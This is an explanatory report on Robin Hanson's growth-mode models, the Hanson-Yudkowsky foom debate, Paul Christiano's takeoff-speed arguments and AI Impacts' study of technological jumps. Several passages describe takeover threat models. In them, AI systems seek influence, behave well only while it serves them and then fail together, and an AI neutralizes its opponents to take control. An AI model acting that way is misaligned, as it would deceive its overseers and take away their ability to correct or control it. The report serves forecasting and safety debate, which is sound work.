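# Robin Hanson's influence on the slow-takeoff view of AI: Paul Christiano, AI Impacts and takeoff models

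## What did Robin Hanson argue about how advanced AI would arrive?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about the economics of machine intelligence since the 1990s. He expects machines that can do most human work to change the world about as thoroughly as farming and industry did, through many firms and many inventions at once. Writers on AI use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a noticeable effect on the world to transforming it. They disagree about how long a takeoff would last and whether its gains would spread or stay in one place. People would have some chance to respond to a change they saw building up across the economy, but almost none if one laboratory overtook them in a week. Later work on AI forecasting, including Paul Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and the growth models of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, addressed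 many of the questions Hanson had raised.

Hanson set out his view most fully in late 2008, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected it. The debate ran through a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a takeoff in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world within days to a few years. It is the extreme case of a local takeoff, in which the gains stay inside a single project or firm.

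Yudkowsky's case starts from a feedback loop, an idea he credited to I. J. Good. A machine that is good at designing machines can improve its own design, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. This loop can run inside one project. Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts that extend old trends beyond the point where the loop begins. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, came from human engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason to expect the same pace from better-designed minds running a million times faster. He predicted that progress would speed up but declined to say by how much.

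Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Two million years of growth

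Hanson based his expectations on economic history. His working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000) starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output in prehistory, so De Long inferred it from population, using the link between how fast a poor population grows and how much each person has. Hanson's series of 54 data points kept most of De Long's figures but replaced those from before 10,000 B.C., which were forty-year-old speculations, with newer estimates based partly on genetics. These put the population at about ten thousand around two million B.C. and about half a million around 750,000 B.C.

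Hanson then looked for a simple curve to fit the economic data. He first tried adding up several exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast-doubling term can be negligible for a very long time, but it eventually outgrows the slower ones and from then on determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson calls each such era a growth mode. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. A hyperbola, the curve of continuous acceleration that some earlier population researchers had used, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

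One of the four terms, which doubled every 58 years, matched no recognizable era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried instead to combine the terms with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for inputs that may either replace or support each other. For two modes with outputs x and y, it gives a total of (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the outputs are simply added. When a is very large, the total is the larger of the two outputs, and the economy switches abruptly once the new mode overtakes the old. When a is close to zero, the modes support each other and the transition takes longer.

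With this formula, three modes were enough. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming, where the two competed for the same land and labor, and 0.094 for the shift from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation was that better farming freed workers for industry, while farms often adopted industrial technology.

| Growth mode (CES fit) | Doubling time | Speed relative to the mode before | Growth in world output |
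|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 580-fold by 2000 |

In round numbers, each growth mode multiplied world output a few hundred times and ran at least a hundred times faster than the one before it. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. If the next mode were a hundred times faster than industry, the economy would double about every 55 days.

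Hanson's own figures vary widely around this one. The CES fit puts industry's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years and treats the world as still in the middle of a long transition to that rate. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The sum of four exponentials gives a range of 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the first version of the work to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years.

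These are large conclusions from very few cases. The data contain two transitions between economic modes, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains, which is not a measure of output. The hundredfold speed-up at the industrial revolution also depends on the CES fit. With the observed 15-year doubling time, industry is only about 60 times faster than farming. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. During the 2008 debate, he estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

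The dates are even less certain. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth because it placed the arrival of industry about forty years too late.

Holden Karnofsky notes in *a note on historical economic growth* that the same history may reflect one continuous acceleration rather than distinct modes. He describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt he knows of to ask whether a still faster mode could follow. David Roodman, who later modeled the same history for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study output, not just population, over so long a span.

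Many people call Hanson's view "gradual", which is accurate in the sense that the change he described is continuous with economic history and spreads across the economy as farming and industry did, but it is extremely fast in calendar time. In one illustrative transition he drew, a growth mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous level. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million B.C. and 2040. Christiano's later term "slow takeoff" can mislead in the same way, because his definition requires only that world output double over four years before it first doubles in one.

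### From helping workers to replacing them

A curve fitted to past output gives no reason why machines in particular should start a new mode. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), supplied one by adding computers to a standard growth model. Output in the simplest version is

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labor is the sum of human workers and any machines intelligent enough to stand in for them.

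While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output. Once computers become cheap enough, firms can profit by building machines that do the workers' jobs, and the labor force can then grow as fast as firms can manufacture those machines.

The effect on growth is simple to calculate. If technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate h and computer prices fall at rate p, output grows at the rate

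g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halving every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, close to the world's usual rate. When machines take over the work, labor's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth then rises to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

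Part of the increase comes from the numerator, where falling computer prices now count for far more. The rest comes from the denominator, which shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because reinvested output now buys labor as well as equipment.

Hanson tested how much the result depends on his assumptions. If people reserve some jobs for humans, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If technology improves with production experience rather than at a fixed rate, growth becomes much more explosive. In that case, even a small drop in labor's weight, from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. In most versions of the model, wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on, though people who own a share of the capital can still get richer.

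In a more realistic version of Hanson's model, computers take over many kinds of job in order, starting with those where humans have the least advantage, so machine intelligence isn't invented on any particular date. The shift can still be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

However, the model cannot settle Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky, because it assumes competitive markets and a single price at which everyone can buy computers. Those assumptions guarantee that the gains spread, so Hanson needed a separate argument to show that one project would not keep the gains for itself.

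### Why one project would not run away with it

In the opening posts of the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan could work.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group developed the mouse, hypertext and early networked computing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Few people have been so right so early about an important technology, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had never become unusually productive, even at improving its own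 tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tool.

Hanson used the term "lumpiness" for the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. If a product's quality depends on one or two crucial choices, the firm that gets them right may end up far ahead, but if it depends on thousands of minor choices, luck evens out and competitors stay closer together. Firms also narrow the gap by copying what leaks out of their rivals, sharing technical standards, and buying from one another, so a winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson granted that the earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every competitor. The gains from farming and industry were far less concentrated, which he attributed mainly to information leaking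 more easily.

Hanson gave more evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that academic citations follow much the same distribution in every field, with the most-cited papers accounting for a fairly small share of the total. He also said that the performance of the best locomotive of each period rose fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump in progress, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Citations are a loose proxy here because they measure how much attention an idea received, not how much it improved a machine. The locomotive record is more relevant, though it concerns one machine in one industry.

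Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added to it. The addition he cared about most was recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought recursivity and the compounding of early gains explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that redesigns itself changes the mind doing the inventing, which Engelbart's mouse and hypertext system did not do. Yudkowsky also doubted that knowledge would leak as freely between AI projects with different values as it had among Engelbart's fellow scientists. Although rivals can copy a design, they cannot use computing power that an AI has seized and is defending. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams making tools.

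The main question is whether the history of human invention applies to machines that invent. In every case Hanson cites, human minds did the work at roughly constant speed. If that is why single large advances were rare, we can learn little from his evidence about software that improves itself. But progress may have been smooth because useful knowledge is practical, detailed and scattered among many people, and in that case a much faster mind would face the same obstacle. Yudkowsky's argument about sped-up engineers is a good reason to expect rapid progress, which Hanson also expected, but a much weaker reason to expect that progress to stay concentrated in one place.

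### Emulations, language models and Hanson's position since

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be ems, computer emulations of particular human brains, rather than programs written by hand. If someone could record a brain's connections and simulate them accurately enough, the simulation should be able to do whatever the original could, even if nobody understood how it worked. In 2008 he judged from technological trends that emulation would take about two to six decades. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success with hand-written programs was many decades away.

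He based his book *The Age of Em* on this expectation. The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) identifies the slow arrival of other kinds of AI as one of the book's most important assumptions. It also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson relied on informal surveys of researchers and set aside more rigorous ones. The growth argument does not depend on emulations, since the 2001 model treats an emulation and a programmed machine alike.

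By 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he again argued from the lumpiness of progress. If human-level AI depended on a single discovery, expected in about two hundred years, there would be a half-percent chance of it in any given year, including the next. If it takes many small steps and researchers are at most halfway through them, the chance of finishing within five years is far smaller. He told AI Impacts that foom was possible but that many people still overestimated its probability.

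Hanson has also taken seriously the possibility that people could lose their jobs suddenly. In a post on Overcoming Bias, *robots took most jobs insurance*, he proposed financial assets that would pay workers if, for example, the share of people in the labor force fell from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. He called this plausible, though he was fairly sure that most investors saw it as remote. Many competing firms could automate the same jobs at about the same time, so it would not require a foom.

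Hanson's remarks on AI in 2026 have been more about its usefulness than about takeoff. Two of them appear in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #170*. In one, Hanson describes language models as research assistants that sit beside him all the time and make decent first attempts, but "can't be trusted on their own". In the other, after news that a Google DeepMind agent had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, he asked what the average solution was worth to society in dollars. Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong question, because the solutions mattered mainly as a sign of what such systems would be able to do next. Hanson doesn't withdraw or restate his case against foom in either remark, but the question about dollars is consistent with how he has always measured AI, by what it adds to output.

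## What did Paul Christiano keep from Hanson, and what did he reject?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Hanson that AI will probably transform the whole economy before any single system can overpower it. But he argues for this differently and is far more worried about the outcome.

Christiano made his case in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), an essay on his blog. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of one of Christiano's arguments, points out that the takeoff he describes is much faster than in any mainstream view.

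Christiano also argues that a slower takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner. He compares the world just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under each kind of takeoff. If takeoff is fast, that world looks much like today's because weaker systems have achieved little, and economic growth then goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems have already transformed the economy.

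Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had commented on it section by section. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, and so expect the big effects later, counting from the present. He also said that he had never predicted 3,000% growth and mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

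### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's core argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would still transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. Investors would also have a reason to fund it. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it, and collecting the profits in the meantime.

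He treats self-improvement the same way. He accepts that AI which develops better AI will lead to runaway growth, but he expects AI to be mediocre at that job before it is great at it. In the 2021 exchange, he said AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are and its abilities take about a year to double. He saw no reason for this to wait until they doubled in ten seconds. He argued that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have foomed first.

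Yudkowsky mostly grants that there will be worse versions, but he disputes how much they will do and how long they will last. A nuclear pile fizzles out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and runs away if each produces 1.001, and it may go from the first state to the second in an hour. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. These examples show a gap in Christiano's argument, because a slightly worse technology does not always have slightly smaller effects, and even when it does, the better one may arrive in less than four years. The argument from investment helps close this gap only if firms can quickly put the weaker systems to profitable use.

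Human evolution is an awkward case for Christiano because chimpanzee and human brains are similar, yet only humans build spaceships. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, roughly converted this gap to AI's timescale. The roughly seven million years between chimp and human are a small part of the 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about a year, too short for chimp-level AI to double the economy.

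Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology. A trait that is not under selection can improve abruptly when a small change happens to help it. AI developers, however, will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they will take any easy improvement early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it sets one up, but few companies overlook something so obvious.

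Christiano's answer persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimp analogy. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a modest change to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change before weaker systems have time to transform the economy. Christiano's answer weakens the evidence for a sudden jump, but it gives little direct evidence that machine intelligence will improve smoothly.

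Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that research on human uniqueness pointed to several modest improvements in the brain rather than a new architecture. He said that evidence of an important architectural difference could change his mind. He also argued that humans displaced their rivals because other species, unlike competing firms and countries, could not share in human innovations.

### How much came from Hanson?

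In the comments on his essay, Christiano called Hanson a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff. When a reader asked whether Hanson would disagree with anything in the essay, Christiano replied that Hanson makes many more detailed claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has lots of parts. Christiano disagreed with many of these claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

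Alexander wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano, whose essay revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Alexander thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, the route Hanson expected. Christiano's argument applies to any kind of AI that people can build in better and worse versions.

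There is good evidence that Christiano knew Hanson's view and placed himself on the same side, but much less evidence that he took his main argument from it. The two overlap on lumpiness. Christiano writes that past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights, which is close to Hanson's claim that most progress comes in small steps. But Hanson relies on those small steps to explain why one project would not get far ahead of the rest, while Christiano relies more on competition to build the next-best thing.

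### Hanson's forecast can fail Christiano's test

Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode does not necessarily count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. The following calculation is this report's own. Take an economy that doubles every 15 years and add a new sector that doubles every 55 days, the round figure that follows from Hanson's growth modes. If t is the number of days since the new sector became as large as the rest of the economy, total output is proportional to

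Y(t) = 2^(t/5479) + 2^(t/55)

The first four-year doubling ends at about t = −33, when output reaches twice its level of four years earlier. The first one-year doubling ends only about 27 days later, at about t = −6. The two intervals overlap by about eleven months, so the forecast fails the test.

The new sector grows so fast that it is negligible until a few months before it dominates. A smoother transition could satisfy the forecast, and Hanson's CES formula allows for one when its parameter a is low. The forecast holds when a is below about 0.19 and fails above it. Hanson fitted a = 0.094 to the shift from farming to industry, and with that value the first four-year doubling ends about 22 months before the first one-year doubling begins. He fitted a = 2.4 to the shift from hunting to farming, which is too high for the forecast to hold.

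In 2021 Christiano instead described AI research accelerating continuously, with doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. If the doubling time of world output also halved at each step, from four years to two to one, output would easily pass the test. Hanson's hundredfold speed-up equals between six and seven such halvings, but in the simple calculation above it happens almost at once.

The two men also read economic history differently. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes to Christiano the view that AI is another, faster step in continuous, hyperbolic growth. Hanson had rejected continuous acceleration in favor of separate growth modes. Both expect AI to continue a very old pattern, but people would have more warning under Christiano's version.

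### The AlphaGo complaint

Yudkowsky thought Hanson and Christiano both made the mistake of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away each exception. In 2021 he wrote that the sort of person persuaded by Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* was the sort who had been persuaded by Hanson in 2008 and then "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo", by the language model GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had expected.

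Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump. Computer Go had been a small field in which individual programmers set the records until a large laboratory took it up, and he would expect a jump of a few years' progress when that happens. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before it could transform the world, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

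Christiano admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened in Go, and called his account more of a prediction than an explanation. He suggested checking it by measuring how fast playing strength had risen with time or with spending. Six days later, when he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano asked whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs.

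Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for predictions he hadn't made. Christiano offered to bet on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, whose revenue he expected to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. They could not agree on terms. Yudkowsky's view had likewise allowed for AlphaGo without predicting it, which makes the charge of being caught out hard to assess. Christiano's explanation also has a weakness, because it justifies expecting smooth progress only if the technology that matters most comes from a crowded field, and Yudkowsky thought it might come from a neglected corner of one.

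### Is world output the right thing to measure?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks world output is a poor guide to how fast takeoff is going. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output rises only once AI can do economically useful work and businesses have had time to adopt it. An AI might need different abilities to take control, and perhaps less time, since it would only have to neutralize its opponents. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth picks up, or years after.

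Kokotajlo compares this with European colonial expansion, though he puts little weight on a single historical analogy. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until much later. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was unconvinced because he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Firms could then use each generation widely enough to speed up growth in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived.

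Yudkowsky had raised a related objection, that regulation would keep useful AI out of housing, medicine and transport until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano answered that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse.

These objections weaken the doubling test more than they weaken the idea of gradual progress. The test depends on both how steadily AI improves and how quickly the economy puts it to use. Smooth progress in AI could still fail the test if businesses were slow to adopt it.

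### The same takeoff, different fears

Christiano was never sure that takeoff would be slow. In late 2021 he gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps a 10–20% chance of the wilder kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagined. He gave a similar chance that there would be no singularity, meaning no runaway growth in technology. He thought even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, so people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

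Hanson drew the opposite conclusion about preparation. In his 2019 interview he said it was too early to put much effort into AI safety, and compared it with asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He expected people to have more knowledge and resources later, and to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He also worried that years of early warnings would teach the public to ignore a real one. He accepted that a foom would justify early work, since nobody could act once it had started, but he doubted one would happen and had heard few other reasons to hurry.

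In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described another kind of disaster, in which no single system suddenly takes over. In the first part, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they care about. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that serves them, until many fail at once and people cannot recover control.

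In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) answered with the economics of agency, which studies people who hire others whose actions are hard to observe. Such agents can keep some extra gain for themselves, called an agency rent. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that these rents would become catastrophic as AIs grew more capable, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are as smart as an agent can be, and still find that the rents are limited. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably be better off with more capable advisers. He thought that anyone who said AI was different should have to argue for it.

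Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He said it did not. AIs could earn ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use them outside the jobs people had given them. Humanity might become richer and still lose most of its say over the future. The principal-agent literature estimates how much an agent can extract but doesn't cover what a large population of agents might do with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson concluded that this literature neither contradicts Christiano's story nor adds much to it.

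Hanson objected in the comments that he had only assigned a burden of argument, and that people can dismiss any economic theory by pointing to its assumptions. His complaint about being misread is fair, but the reply still answers his main point. Hanson says in his own post that AIs might save and eventually control most capital, but he treats this as a well-known concern separate from Christiano's. In Christiano's account, the two are closely connected. They still disagree about whether AIs with that much wealth would turn against people, and agency models cannot settle that question.

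Christiano has since become much more alarmed. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he said that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). On November 9 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

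A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at around 10%. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers did not slow down, and said people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

That timetable leaves little time for a four-year doubling before superintelligence. Takeoff could still be slow by his definition if even superintelligence took years to speed up the economy, but without the warning period he described in 2018. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked him what it would mean if AI began to look alarming and the world ended less than four years later, before output had doubled. Christiano answered that some important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed, and that he wouldn't trust it much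 by then.

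## Does the history of technology support the expectation of gradual progress?

Yudkowsky accused Hanson and Christiano of treating smooth progress as normal and explaining away the exceptions. One way to test this charge is to count how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. Katja Grace has led that work at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that she and Christiano started in 2014.

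Grace knew Hanson long before then. In 2012 she and two others joined his blog, Overcoming Bias, to give him more time to write a book, and it became his personal blog again in 2013. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* also lists a recorded discussion of AI risk between them from May 2023. None of this shows that he inspired her study of technological jumps, and the study's acknowledgements do not name him. Grace herself has pointed to Yudkowsky, whose paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* called for a new field of research on such questions. She helped edit the paper as a junior employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), that she saw some of AI Impacts' work as an answer to that call.

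The study bears on Hanson's claim that large lumps in progress are rare. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence. The study cannot test his growth modes, which concern whole economies, or his claim that gains spread among firms, since a technology could improve smoothly while a single company owned it.

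### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes, and offered rewards, which Discover reported were $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for historical data on some measure of each technology, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day.

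AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. For each new record, a researcher decides which stretch of earlier history best represents the trend, usually treating it as a straight line or an exponential. For a straight line, the size of the jump is

jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

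Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. The formula subtracts the five years that passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as a jump.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clear case of a sudden jump in progress. By 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen slowly to just under 30 K, about the limit that theory seemed to set. A new class of ceramics reached 35 K that year and 93 K in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate as 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the 58 K gain between 1986 and 1987 equals about 141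 years of progress, or a jump of 140 years after subtracting the one year that had passed. Afterwards the record kept rising faster than it had before the jump, by about 5.7 K a year.

The result can depend heavily on which trend the researcher chooses. A single straight line through the whole history of land speed records shows no jump of more than ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* uses several shorter lines and finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-powered cars. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against the usual straight or exponential trends, but none when measured against a hyperbola. Hanson faced a similar choice with world output, where fitting a hyperbola likewise turns separate eras into one continuous acceleration.

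AI Impacts deals with this by having a researcher judge whether each jump clearly breaks from a well-established trend. It calls the jumps that pass "robust".

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts (2015) examined 38 measures of progress in a study it updated until 2021. It found ten events that robustly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge.

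The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but ships held the speed record for the crossing until an aircraft had enough range to make it. The record then reflected sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed all at once. The modified bomber that made the flight went about four times as fast as the best liner. For the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, that was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

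The jump in ship size with the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, had a different cause. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted to build an enormous ship, and it was about five times as heavy as any before it. That put it about 400 years ahead of the trend, or only 11 to 13 years ahead if the trend is modeled as a hyperbola. The ship lost money for years and never filled its holds.

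AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they track a technology's purpose. The size of a ship such as the *Great Eastern* is a feature of the product, while a performance measure is closer to the product's purpose.

| Kind of measure | Measures checked | Measures with a jump of over 100 years | Such jumps per measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 3 | 0.4 |
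| Performance of a product | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |

These figures include jumps that were not robust, and six performance measures are too few to establish a rule. But they suggest that a technology can improve suddenly on some measure without becoming more useful to the same degree.

Of the 38 measures, 12 (about a third) had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it looked at technologies that someone suspected had jumped, and nobody knows how many smoother ones people passed over. About fifty of the suggestions also remained unexamined or unfinished. The chance of a jump at a particular point, such as the arrival of human-level AI, is much lower than the chance of one somewhere in the record, since some of the measures cover thousands of years.

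The method can also miss jumps. It needs at least two earlier values to establish a trend, and it excludes cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time. It counts a completely new technology only if that technology competes on a measure that people were already improving.

The share of progress that comes from jumps is more informative about lumpiness. Large robust jumps accounted for an average of only about 14% of the progress in a trend, even though AI Impacts went looking for jumps. This supports Hanson's view that most progress comes in smaller steps. But the exceptions can matter a great deal, since the average was 38% in trends that had at least one large robust jump.

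### Nuclear weapons: the wrong measure, or a sudden rise in spending?

Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was this large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

The first atomic bombs may not have made explosive energy suddenly cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the weapon's development. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

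One objection is that anyone can find or avoid a jump in technological progress by choosing the right measure. AI Impacts replies, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find plenty of small ones. That is a fair reason to expect AI's economic value to grow steadily. It gives less reason to expect the same of military power, because a nuclear bomb that one aircraft could carry changed warfare without being cheaper per ton of TNT equivalent.

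Another objection is that a sudden rise in spending, rather than the technology itself, may have caused the jump. The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the bomb, spread over a few years. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* considers the reverse explanation, that people could see a large natural jump ahead and spent the money to reach it. Few physicists thought such weapons plausible before about 1939, so there had been little time for smaller investments. If spending caused the jump, the case is less relevant to AI the more money the field already attracts. That investment is also why Christiano expects few easy gains to remain. Heavy spending beforehand would not have removed the jump if physics caused it.

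### Would AI be an exception?

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts started from the premise that technologies rarely jump ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. It asked whether anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, should make such a jump more likely. It found no compelling reason to think so, but left the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

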